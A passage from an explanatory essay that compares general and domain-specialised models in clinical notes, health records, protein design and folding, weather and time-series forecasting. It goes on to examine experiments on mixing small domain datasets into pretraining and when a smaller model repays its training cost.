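| T5-Base | 220 million | general | 4.5 × 10^19 | 81.8 | 66.2 | 59.4 |
| T5-Base, then notes | 220 million | general, then notes | 6.2 × 10^19 | 85.2 | 68.9 | 60.5 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | notes | 5.3 × 10^19 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 65.2 |
| RoBERTa | 345 million | general | 4.6 × 10^21 | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
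| GatorTron | 345 million | notes | 3.5 × 10^21 | 88.3 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | medical papers, some notes | 4.3 × 10^21 | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |

The clinical models beat general ones of the same size in both groups, and RoBERTa lost despite using the most computation. The training text probably explains these gaps, since computation and size can't.

The evidence for training from scratch is weaker. Clinical-T5-Base, the from-scratch model, beat the adapted T5-Base on all three tasks, but it also trained on about three times as many clinical tokens. Adapting the already available T5-Base takes about 1.7 × 10^19 operations, a third of what training Clinical-T5-Base took. A badly chosen learning rate may also have held the adapted model back, according to the paper.

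Clinical notes may need to be only a small share of the training data. BioClinRoBERTa had or tied for the best score in every column, though notes supplied only 3% of its training tokens. PubMedGPT, a larger model trained only on medical papers, scored ten points higher than GatorTron on the US licensing exam but lower on all three of these measures.

Training a small clinical model can also pay for itself through cheaper use. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. General tokenizers also need about 12% more tokens for the same notes. Leaving out fine-tuning, the number of tokens a hospital must process before the small model becomes cheaper overall is

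3 × P_small × T / (1.12 × P_large − P_small)

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens in the small model's pretraining. For a 770-million-parameter clinical model that matches a general one with 3 billion, this gives about 34 billion tokens, and the paper puts it at about 40 billion. The University of Florida's health system writes about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so a single task that reads every note once would take over two years to repay the training. Lang1-1B has little chance of repaying its cost this way against Llama 3.2 1B, because the two are about the same size. The case for it has to rest on accuracy.

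### General models that read coded records

Hospitals also keep structured records, which are lists of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* that a general model can do as well on these records as a specialised one.

The researchers replaced each code with its ordinary description and converted the resulting text into a list of numbers with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general model. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to make predictions from those numbers. The specialised model, CLMBR-T-Base, has 141 million parameters and was trained on coded records from 2.57 million Stanford patients. The main test covers 15 prediction tasks on other Stanford patients. The last column shows results for a simpler method that only counts codes and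 values, with no pretraining.

| AUROC (%) | Specialised model | General model | Counting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, readmission, intensive care | 82.4 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Abnormal lab results | 83.2 | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| New diagnoses | 70.7 | 71.4 | 75.8 |
| Chest X-ray findings | 71.3 | 72.2 | 68.6 |
| **Average** | 76.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 |

The specialised model led only in the first row, the one closest to Lang1's tasks. Its lead there was about as large as Lang1's average lead over Llama, but none of the three differences in that row was statistically significant on its own. Counting codes did better than both models on average, so neither kind of pretraining helped much once there were enough labels. Combining the two pretrained models gave 78.8%, which suggests that each had learned something the other hadn't.

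Hegselmann and colleagues then tested both models on the UK Biobank, a health database covering several hundred thousand volunteers. The general model averaged 75.1% and the specialised model, CLMBR-T-Base, averaged 73.6%. CLMBR-T-Base's fixed vocabulary included only 16% of the British codes. When the researchers limited the general model to the same 16%, its lead fell by about half.

These results don't contradict Lang1's. Descriptions of diagnosis codes use ordinary medical English, which general models were trained on a lot of, while rushed ward notes are full of local abbreviations. The general model also took nearly 22 hours to process the Stanford data, compared with six minutes for the specialised one.

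*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches at a children's hospital in Toronto. An existing text model converts the description of each medical event into numbers once, and the hospital stores the result. A second model, with about 115 million parameters, starts from random weights and learns from the hospital's records how events follow one another. This system beat a method that feeds each patient's whole record to a text model on 69 of 74 predictions, and used 329 times less computation. When the hospital described the same events in different words, the system kept 97% of the AUROC of a model trained on the new descriptions.

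## Proteins and weather: data that is not language

People write code and clinical notes, and a general model has usually trained on similar text. Protein sequences and air pressure maps contain no words, so pretraining on English should help much less with them. Most of the leading systems for protein modeling and weather forecasting are domain-specific models.

### How ESM learns from strings of amino acids

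A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein of 300 amino acids becomes a sequence of 300 letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Public databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences but far fewer measured structures, because measuring each structure takes laboratory work.

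ESM is a family of protein language models that researchers at Facebook began in 2019. In *Biological Structure and Function Emerge from Scaling Unsupervised Learning to 250 Million Protein Sequences*, Rives, Meier and colleagues (2019) started from random weights and used BERT's method of predicting hidden tokens, with amino acids as the tokens. A model that assigns equal probability to all 20 amino acids has a loss of −log(1/20), or about 3.0.

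To do better, the model has to learn patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and the other negative. A mutation that changes the first may break the protein unless another mutation changes the second. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related species. A model that can predict one from the other has learned something about the protein's shape from sequences alone.

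Nobody programs this chemistry into ESM, and its training data contains no English. It is a niche model built by a fully general method.

### What AlphaFold's designers built in

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. It learns from data, but its designers also built in a great deal of structural knowledge.

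AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for the protein's evolutionary relatives and lines up their sequences, which makes it easy to find positions that change together. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, describing how the two relate in space. A *triangle update* then revises each pair's entry by looking at every third amino acid. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, and the update helps the network keep its entries consistent with that. This takes a lot of computation, because a protein of 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries in the table, and checking each against all 300 amino acids makes 27 million combinations per update.

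AlphaFold's success counts against reading the bitter lesson as advice to leave out domain knowledge. Experts built in what they knew about proteins, and their system won by a wide margin. Sutton's argument allows for such wins in the short term, so it remains open whether a network with less built-in knowledge could later catch up.

### How much of that knowledge a plain network can do without

In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) describe AlphaFold's special parts as attempts to hard-code current understanding of how structures form. Their model does not use aligned sequences from related proteins, a table of amino-acid pairs or triangle updates. It uses standard transformer blocks, like those in language models, and generates atom positions from an amino-acid sequence much as an image generator produces a picture from a caption.

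The training method is flow matching. The program takes the atom positions of a known structure, x, and an equal number of random positions, ε. It then blends them:

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε

The blend is pure noise at t = 0 and the real structure at t = 1. The network receives the blend, t and the sequence, and predicts the velocity x − ε, the direction and distance each atom must travel. The penalty is the average squared error per atom. To fold a new protein, the program starts from noise and moves the atoms along the predicted velocities in small steps.

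Rotating a protein does not change what it is. Many earlier networks have this symmetry built in, which is the sort of physics that Cranmer considered essential to build into networks for lattice field theory. Wang and colleagues left the symmetry out of their network's design and rotated the training structures at random, so that the network would learn it from examples.

SimpleFold's largest version has 3 billion parameters, and its developers report that it is competitive with the best folding models on standard tests. A version with 100 million parameters reaches about 90% of the larger one's performance and can run on an ordinary laptop.

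SimpleFold still uses some domain knowledge. Part of its penalty measures distances between nearby atoms, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies a reference shape for each amino acid. SimpleFold also takes its description of the sequence from a frozen ESM-2 model with 3 billion parameters, so it relies on that model's pretraining, although the pretraining was on proteins.

SimpleFold relies more heavily on earlier models through its training data. The largest version trained on about 9 million structures predicted by other models, many of them by AlphaFold, and around 160,000 structures from experiments, which made up under 2% of the total. The training examples therefore supplied at least some of the knowledge that Apple's team had removed from the network's design. SimpleFold shows that a plain network can learn what AlphaFold learned, but not that it could have done so from the experimental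 structures alone.

### GPT-4b micro: a protein model made from a language model

OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how a general model was adapted to proteins. The developers further trained a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, mostly on protein sequences, with some biological text and structures converted to tokens. To many of the sequences they added information such as a description in words, the sequences of evolutionary relatives, or other proteins that interact with the protein. Scientists could then prompt the model, GPT-4b micro, for a protein with particular properties, using up to 64,000 tokens.

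Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing, used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, proteins that turn ordinary adult cells back into stem cells. The natural versions typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells.

For the first protein, SOX2, more than 30% of the model's suggestions were better than the natural version at switching on stem cell markers. They differed from it by an average of more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. For the second, KLF4, 14 of the model's variants beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 round, a hit rate of nearly 50%. An earlier attempt by experts to improve KLF4 had produced one success in 19.

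These are impressive laboratory results, but they say little about the value of starting from GPT-4o. OpenAI compares the hit rates with those of conventional screens, which change only a few amino acids at a time. It reports no version of the model that started from random weights and trained on the same proteins. The most plausible benefit of the general start is that the model could already read instructions and descriptions in English. (Retro also has a connection to OpenAI, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in it.)

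### GPT-6 designs proteins by reasoning and writing code

GPT-4b micro had already been specialised by the time anyone used it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes general models that propose a protein's shape by reasoning about it and running ordinary code, without using a specialised biology model to generate the design.

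In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins meant to attach to one of five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 showed evidence of binding, or 10.9%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, gives the hits for each target:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
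| TrkA | 1 |

Every target had at least one hit, but more than half of the hits were on a single target.

Specialised models still did two important jobs in this experiment. GPT-6.2 supplied the three-dimensional shapes, but SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids to form them, and two structure predictors, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, then helped select which candidates to make. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of a mixed system, and it does not show how many designs would have bound without the specialised models.

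The Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026) compares GPT-6's experimental success rate in protein design with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different targets and screening. RFdiffusion also now has successors.

In a second set of experiments, the general models wrote new amino-acid sequences for existing structures. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) kept their ability to bind. These rates aren't comparable with the 10.9%, because starting from a protein that already works is easier than inventing one.

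On computer tests the gap between general and specialised models ran in both directions:

| Test | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around given features (MotifBench) | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Placing a small molecule on a protein (PoseBusters) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 (best unreleased model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

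GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first test. OpenAI also acknowledges that memorisation may have raised some scores, because the test structures were public. The result in the last row is the hardest to dismiss, because the general model is far behind the specialist at predicting a structure from its sequence, which is the central problem of the field.

### Claude, the protein databases and the specialists' tools

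General models can also become good at proteins by training on protein data directly. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested whether models had been trained this way. Famous proteins are unsuitable for this test because their sequences appear in many papers, so Tu used 668 proteins from 167 families whose function nobody knows. Each model saw the start of a protein and predicted the next amino acid. Tu repeated the test with the amino acids shuffled and subtracted the shuffled accuracy from the original accuracy to isolate the accuracy that depended on their order.

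| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | general | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | proteins only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | proteins only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | general | 27.4 |
| ESM-2 650M | proteins only | 7.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | general | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | general | 0.9 |

Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model that Tu ran. The test puts ESM-2 at a disadvantage because that model normally uses the sequence on both sides of a gap, but even with both sides it scores 34.6, still below Fable. Claude models did better on larger protein families, as expected of a model trained on sequences. The latest ones could still predict 56 proteins that became public after their training data ended.

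This is a win for a general model, but a poor example of transfer from language, because GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 had also trained on vast amounts of text and scored close to zero. Claude very probably did better because its training data included protein sequences. If so, Anthropic did for proteins roughly what NYU did for hospital notes, at a far larger scale, which was possible because the protein databases are public.

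GPT-6.2 scores near zero at continuing obscure proteins, which makes it more surprising that it can draw shapes that sometimes bind. Its knowledge of shapes may come from textbooks, papers and published structure files, and that would be closer to real transfer. Tu's test covers only sequences, so it can't rule out heavy training on structures.

Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, had 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predict protein structures from the sequences in the latest CASP contest, without using other neural networks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 out of 100 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. Agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 when they had a similar known structure to copy from, but less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when no such structure existed. They were also bad at judging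 their own predictions, because they relied on physics-based scores that were barely better than chance at picking the better of two attempts.

In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang argues that it is too early to declare specialised models obsolete, because general models mostly draw on memorised biological data. The sharp drop in general models' performance without databases or templates fits that view. But AlphaFold, a specialised model, also relies on evolutionary relatives and known structures, so the difference may be one of degree.

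An agent can use specialised models to work on proteins. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22 to 35% of individual designs binding, two to three times GPT-6.2's rate. Specialised models generated the designs. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, lists RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN, ESMFold and several others among the tools. Claude ran these tools, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained which ones to use, what tends to go wrong and which scores to trust.

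Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits Claude's high success rate to ESMFold2, the model that scored the candidates. Human protein designers have the same tools, but ESMFold2 was only a few months old and few of them were using it yet. Claude used it because the prompt included an instruction to do so. Wilke takes this explanation from Brandon Frenz, a biochemist with over a decade of experience in protein design.

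For a drug company, this arrangement costs less than training any model, but it is still expensive. Anthropic allowed up to $10,000 of computing per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that the company later had an unreleased general model rewrite the code of more than 30 specialised biology models, making them about four times faster on average. Better general models can thus make specialised models more useful.

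### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

Weather forecasters had much better hand-written knowledge than biologists did. For decades they have relied mainly on programs that divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics from one moment to the next. These programs need supercomputers and have improved steadily but slowly.

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on two kinds of data, which it described in *How We're Supporting Better Tropical Cyclone Prediction with AI* (2025) when it released the model for testing. One is a reconstruction of past weather over the whole Earth, based on millions of observations. The other is a record of the path, strength and size of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones over 45 years. That is a small number of storms for training a large network, but a storm moves with the winds around it, and the global data contains many examples of those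 winds.

Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying method in *Skillful Joint Probabilistic Weather Forecasting from Marginals*. The network takes recent weather and predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours later, then takes its own prediction as input and repeats the step. Random noise inside the network makes each run come out differently, so many runs give a range of possible paths. The training penalty for a quantity such as wind speed is

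average error of the runs − ½ × average difference between the runs

Suppose the true wind is 50 knots. If two runs both predict 40, the penalty is 10. If one predicts 40 and the other 60, the penalty is 10 − 10 = 0. The formula rewards forecasts whose spread matches the real uncertainty, and it would work equally well for electricity demand.

In DeepMind's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were on average 140 km closer to the true position than those of the leading European physics-based system. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. When the model appeared in *Nature* in August 2026, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, as AFP reported in *AI Sharpens Hurricane Forecasts, but Humans Still Call the Shots* (2026).

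Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. The comparison is demanding because the official forecasters can consult every model, including this one. But it covers only part of one season, and a few unusual storms could change the margin.

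The model forecasts only weather, and it does so without a language model. It outperforms physics-based forecasts, but its training data still depends partly on physics. Meteorologists reconstruct past weather by using a physics program to fill the gaps between observations. The network learns from these reconstructions, much as SimpleFold learned from AlphaFold's predictions.

### Language-model weights and ordinary time series

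None of these weather results compares a language model's weights with random weights. Researchers have made that comparison for time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity use or weekly sales.

Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), mostly at Amazon, built the *Chronos* forecasting models by converting numbers into tokens. They divide each series by its average size, so sales of 80, 100 and 120 become 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. They then sort the results into about 4,000 bins, each with its own token. T5, an ordinary language-model network, can then train on the series with the usual next-token loss.

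Since the network was T5, the team could start from random weights or from those of a T5 already trained on English web text. At the larger sizes, the models with language weights improved faster at first but finished with a higher training loss. On forecasting tests, they did about as well as the models with random weights or slightly worse. This pattern resembles the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in tiny code models. Chronos therefore uses the design of a language model but gains nothing from its weights. Its successor, Chronos-2 (2025), is also trained from scratch.

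Other researchers had put pretrained language models inside forecasting systems and reported good results. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three such systems by removing the language model from each, or replacing it with a single simple layer, and training what was left. Using 13 datasets and two measures of error gave them 26 comparisons per system.

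| System | Comparisons in which a simplified version did better |
|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 |

The simplified versions also trained much faster. Keeping the language model didn't help even when the team cut the training data to a tenth, although pretraining usually helps most when data is scarce. Tan and colleagues concluded that the systems' good results came from the simple parts around the language model, such as the step that splits a series into pieces.

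Language models may still be useto a forecaster who has relevant text, since the input in all of these tests was essentially a series of numbers. In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built forecasting tasks in which a short text contains something the numbers don't show, such as a planned closure. They got their best results by prompting Llama 3.1 405B, a general language model, with both the text and the numbers. So a shop that forecasts sales from past sales alone has no reason to use a language model, but one with notes about promotions and building work might.

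Training a large niche model may not be worthwhile either. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examines genomics, satellite images and time series, three fields where developers had pretrained large models on domain data for others to fine-tune. Xu's team compared these models with small ones trained only on labelled data for the task at hand, and carefully chose the small models' design and settings.

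For time series, the small model was an autoregression, a method that is many decades old. It predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones:

next value = c + a₁ × (latest value) + a₂ × (value before that) + …

The program only has to fit c and the weights and choose how far back to look. For genomics and satellite images, the team used small image-style networks. In all three fields, the small models matched or beat the latest pretrained ones. Many developers of pretrained models had compared their models with weaker alternatives, and Jeong and colleagues found something similar in medicine.

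Pretrained forecasters have improved since then. Chronos-2 led three public benchmarks when it came out, and it can forecast a new series without training on it, which matters to a shop that has just opened. But an owner with years of data should still fit a well-tuned autoregression first, because it takes minutes on a laptop and a larger model is only worth running if it forecasts better.

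## Mixing domain data into pretraining from the start

About half of the training text for BloombergGPT and Lang1 came from their own fields. Most data owners who adapt a general model use their own data only after general pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* tests a middle option called specialised pretraining, in which the developer mixes a small share of domain data into the web text from the start of pretraining, then fine-tunes on the same domain data as usual.

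### The experiment

Baek and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, mostly from Dolma, a public collection of general text. They used three domain datasets of about 300 million tokens: chemistry texts, mathematical proofs, and music, much of it folk tunes written out in letters. Domain data made up between 0 and 5% of the pretraining tokens. Because the datasets are so small, the model goes through them many times at the larger shares:

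| Domain share | Domain tokens in pretraining | Passes over the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 million | 0.7 |
| 1% | 2 billion | 7 |
| 2% | 4 billion | 13 |
| 5% | 10 billion | 33 |

The team then fine-tuned every model on the domain dataset alone. They tried several learning rates and warm-up lengths, trained each model on repeated passes through the data until its loss on unseen domain text stopped falling, and kept the best result. Otherwise, the model pretrained without domain data would have had fewer chances to learn the domain.

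### Gains in loss, tokens and model size

Specialised pretraining gave a lower final loss in all three domains:

| Dataset | Reduction in loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |

The reductions in loss are small, but general pretraining needs many more tokens to achieve them. In music, a model with domain data in its mix needed about 114 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 200 billion. Mixing in domain data also raised multiple-choice test scores by up to 6 points in mathematics and up to 4 in music theory.

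The last column compares the small model with what the team calls a 3-billion-parameter model, which they pretrained on 200 billion general tokens and then fine-tuned. A figure of 100% would mean the small model had caught up. On proofs, it surpassed the larger model by a third of the original gap. The company's web summary wrongly says it beat the larger model "by 33%", which is a much bigger claim.

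If the table's columns describe the same runs, the larger model reduced the loss by about 3.5% in chemistry, 2.5% in music and only 1.1% on proofs. So the small model did better on proofs partly because extra size helped so little there.

During pretraining, the loss on general text stayed about the same when domain data made up to 5% of the mix, but rose noticeably at 10%. Compared with a model pretrained on some domain data, a model that had never trained on the domain started fine-tuning with a higher domain loss, needed larger changes to its weights, and forgot more general knowledge as a result.

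### Which domains benefit

Early mixing should help less if the general corpus already covers the domain. Baek's team tested this with English-to-Japanese translation, using small models and a billion tokens of paired sentences. Adding the paired sentences early reduced the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

An owner would like to measure this overlap before paying for a pretraining run, but the usual measures are unreliable. Baek and colleagues tried five, including comparisons of word frequencies and a classifier for distinguishing two kinds of text. All five predicted the gains well in the Japanese experiment. They gave conflicting results across chemistry, proofs and music, and the classifier's ranking was almost the reverse of the true one.

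The loss of a general model after fine-tuning on the domain was the only measure that ranked all three datasets correctly. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the test takes little compute, and an owner would probably fine-tune a general model first anyway. A high loss can also mean that the text is unpredictable, as Barnett's cat genome was, so it doesn't prove that early mixing would help.

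### Why repetition does less harm when diluted

Fine-tuning on the domain alone began to overfit after about five passes, whereas the same data could be repeated 33 times during pretraining with much less damage. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the other text in each batch. A pretraining batch held 2,048 passages, so at a share of 2% about 41 came from the domain and the rest were general. Each update had to suit all of them, which limited changes that only helped the model memorise a particular tune. During fine-tuning, every passage came from the domain, so there was no general text to limit memorisation.

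The benefit lasted into fine-tuning, where the model that had already made 33 passes over the music data overfitted less than the model training on it for the first time.

To predict when repetition starts to hurt, the team split the loss on unseen domain text into two parts:

test loss = training loss + gap

training loss = A T^(−a) + C

gap = B T^g

T is the number of pretraining tokens, and the other letters are positive constants, most of which depend on the domain share. As the run gets longer, the training loss always falls, but the gap between training and test loss grows because the model memorises more of the repeated text. In the fits, g stayed below 1, so the gap grew more and more slowly.

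In an invented example, the training loss is 1 + 2T^(−0.3) and the gap between training and test loss is 0.01T^0.6, where T is in billions of tokens. The test loss falls from 2.04 at 10 billion tokens to 1.65 at 200 billion, then rises to 1.82 at 800 billion, even though the training loss is still falling.

A larger domain share speeds up both parts, so the best share depends on the length of the run. In the music experiments, the best share was 10% for runs of under 30 billion tokens, 5% for runs between 30 billion and about 240 billion, and 2% for longer runs. After fitting the formula to runs with shares of up to 5%, the team correctly predicted that a run at 10% would start to overfit at about 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes. An owner could choose a share in the same way, using a few cheaper runs.

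### Small datasets need a different schedule

The method can fail when the dataset is too small for the length of the training run. Baek and colleagues repeated the music experiment with subsets of 30 million and 3 million tokens. In a run of 40 billion tokens, early mixing still helped with both subsets. In runs of 120 billion or more, it helped less and sometimes hurt. With the 3-million-token subset, even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run repeats the data about 67 times.

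A hospital with 3,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each has 3 million tokens, so specialised pretraining would be a poor choice. NYU Langone, at the other extreme, has 80 billion clinical tokens.

For the subset of 30 million tokens, the team found something better. They took a general model that had trained on 180 billion tokens, then trained it on 20 billion more with a domain share of 1%. This beat every run that had included the domain from the start. The late mixture makes about seven passes over the data, and so does a share of 0.1% over the full 200 billion tokens. So with equal exposure to a small dataset, late mixing worked better than early mixing. That fits badly with the paper's general advice to bring domain data in as early as possible. (The subset of 3 million tokens still overfitted badly.)

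This helps owners who can't afford a pretraining run, because late mixing can start from somebody else's model. It is continued pretraining in which 99% of the text is general. The owner needs suitable general text and preferably a snapshot from before the end of the original training, which is available for the Olmo models but not for most open-weight models.

### How many passes other researchers recommend

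Two other groups have looked for the best number of passes and reached different answers. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce data included German, French and Swahili text, mathematics and scientific papers. When this data was mixed with plenty of general text, the best number of passes reached 15 to 20. That agrees fairly well with the music results, in which shares of 2 to 5% (13 to 33 passes) worked best at 200 billion tokens.

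*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that about five passes over the domain data were best for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. One likely reason these numbers differ from the music experiment's is that the domain data was much less diluted. A single pass took up 2.5 to 10% of the run, compared with only 0.15% in the music experiment, and five passes took up 12.5 to 50%. But the best number of passes hardly changed as the share taken up by a single pass rose from 2.5 to 10%, so dilution may not explain the whole difference.

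In their experiments, a domain's loss was the best predictor of how many passes it tolerated. Domains with a higher loss tolerated fewer, with a correlation of −0.94. Li and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model in which the network learns more of the regularities in the data with each extra pass but also memorises more of the noise. The noisier the data, the sooner the harm from memorising noise outweighs the benefit of further learning. Rushed ward notes full of local abbreviations may well be noisy in this sense, so a hospital shouldn't assume that 33 passes are safe.

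The best number of passes also depends on model size, but the direction of the effect depends on how many tokens each model trains on. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, larger ones overfit sooner and the best number falls towards one. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, which is closer to normal practice, the best number rises slightly. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing on a small model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the full-size one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also reports that the preferred number can change with model size. It notes that more repetition in its experiments also meant more general text and a longer run, so the results can't isolate the effect of repetition.

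### Replay as a defence against forgetting

An owner who starts from downloaded weights can reduce forgetting by mixing general text into the later training. This technique, called replay, can work with very little text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs in which pretraining data made up 1% of the mixture, or about 600,000 tokens in one run of 1,800 steps. Longer runs need more, because a model trained repeatedly on a small sample of general text will overfit to that sample too.

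Developers who continue pretraining on a large scale use a much higher share. *ShopX* (2026) describes a shopping model trained on about 70 billion tokens of shopping data and 35 billion of general text, a ratio its developers chose by experiment. Further pretraining can fail even with plenty of domain text. In their review of earlier work, Doll and colleagues cite a case in which it made a model worse at predicting the target domain.

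Baek and colleagues tested whether replay could prevent overfitting well enough to make early mixing unnecessary, using the music data with 0, 10 and 20% general text in the final stage. Replay slowed the overfitting, but the models with early exposure did better at every setting. Even without replay, they did better than the ordinary model with 10% replay. The researchers don't know why mixing in general text late has a different effect from mixing in domain text early.

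Replay may be worth using anyway. Baek and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kotha and Liang, who found that replay can improve performance on the target task as well as protect general ability, making the target data up to 2.06 times as effective. That multiplier isn't directly comparable with the 1.75 for music, which is based on pretraining tokens.

### When a smaller model repays its training

Baek and colleagues argue that specialised pretraining can pay for itself, as a small clinical model can, because a smaller model costs less to run.

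A rough count shows when, at six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each served one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also uses a ratio of about three to one. For models with 1 and 3 billion parameters:

training the small model: 6 × 1 billion × 200 billion = 1.2 × 10^21 operations

saving per served token: 2 × (3 billion − 1 billion) = 4 × 10^9 operations

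break-even: 1.2 × 10^21 / (4 × 10^9) = 300 billion served tokens

Baek and colleagues put the break-even point at about one trillion tokens, more than three times as many, but they don't show the calculation. Fine-tuning can't explain the difference. Five passes over 300 million tokens add less than 1% to the small model's training compute, and they take more compute for the larger model, which would lower the break-even point.

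The larger model's size may be part of the answer. The team made it by doubling the number of layers in the 1-billion-parameter design, which should give about 2 billion parameters rather than 3. The saving per token would then be half as large, and the break-even would double to 600 billion tokens. The rest could come from trial runs or less efficient hardware use during training, but that is a guess.

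Whichever figure is right, few organisations will reach it. The University of Florida produces 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so training on 300 billion tokens, using each note once, would take 20 years of notes, and a trillion would take 67. A large consumer service could generate that much text far sooner. Epoch AI cites a statement by Sam Altman that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, which would reach 300 billion in three days and a trillion in ten.

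The cost may be small in any case. At the efficiency of Olmo 3 32B, pretraining the small model would take roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, or $2,200 at $2 an hour. A less experienced team could pay far more, since Lang1-1B cost about $180,000 for 1.5 times as many tokens. At the lower price, staff time would cost much more than training or serving.

### The comparison the experiment left out

DatologyAI, the company behind the study, sells data curation. Its curated text was part of the pretraining data for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, and its summary of the experiment ends by inviting readers to book a call. The experiment is well controlled, and the team reports where the method fails. But the choice of baseline made specialised pretraining look more useful than it may be in practice.

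Baek and colleagues compared the model given domain data from the start with a general model that had the same training budget of 200 billion tokens, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of early mixing. But an owner deciding whether to pay for pretraining has a much stronger alternative in existing open models. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many of the best small open models were trained on 4 to 30 trillion tokens.

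If the best multiplier for token savings, 1.75, still held for longer runs, 200 billion tokens with early mixing would be worth about 350 billion without it. A downloaded model might have been trained on 4 trillion, more than eleven times as many. To match that, the owner would need a run of about 2.3 trillion tokens, which would raise the break-even point against a 3-billion-parameter model from 300 billion served tokens to 3.4 trillion. The owner would save nothing on serving compared with a downloaded 1-billion-parameter model.

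Early mixing could be more competitive than this at larger scales. With 300 million tokens of domain data, its advantage grew as pretraining got longer, and it was also larger for larger models. Very long general pretraining may also make a model harder to adapt. Seto and colleagues cite research in which overtrained models did worse after fine-tuning, which resembles the ossification in Hernandez and colleagues' code models. An easy test would be to fine-tune a well-trained open-weight model on the same music data, but Baek and colleagues don't report doing so.

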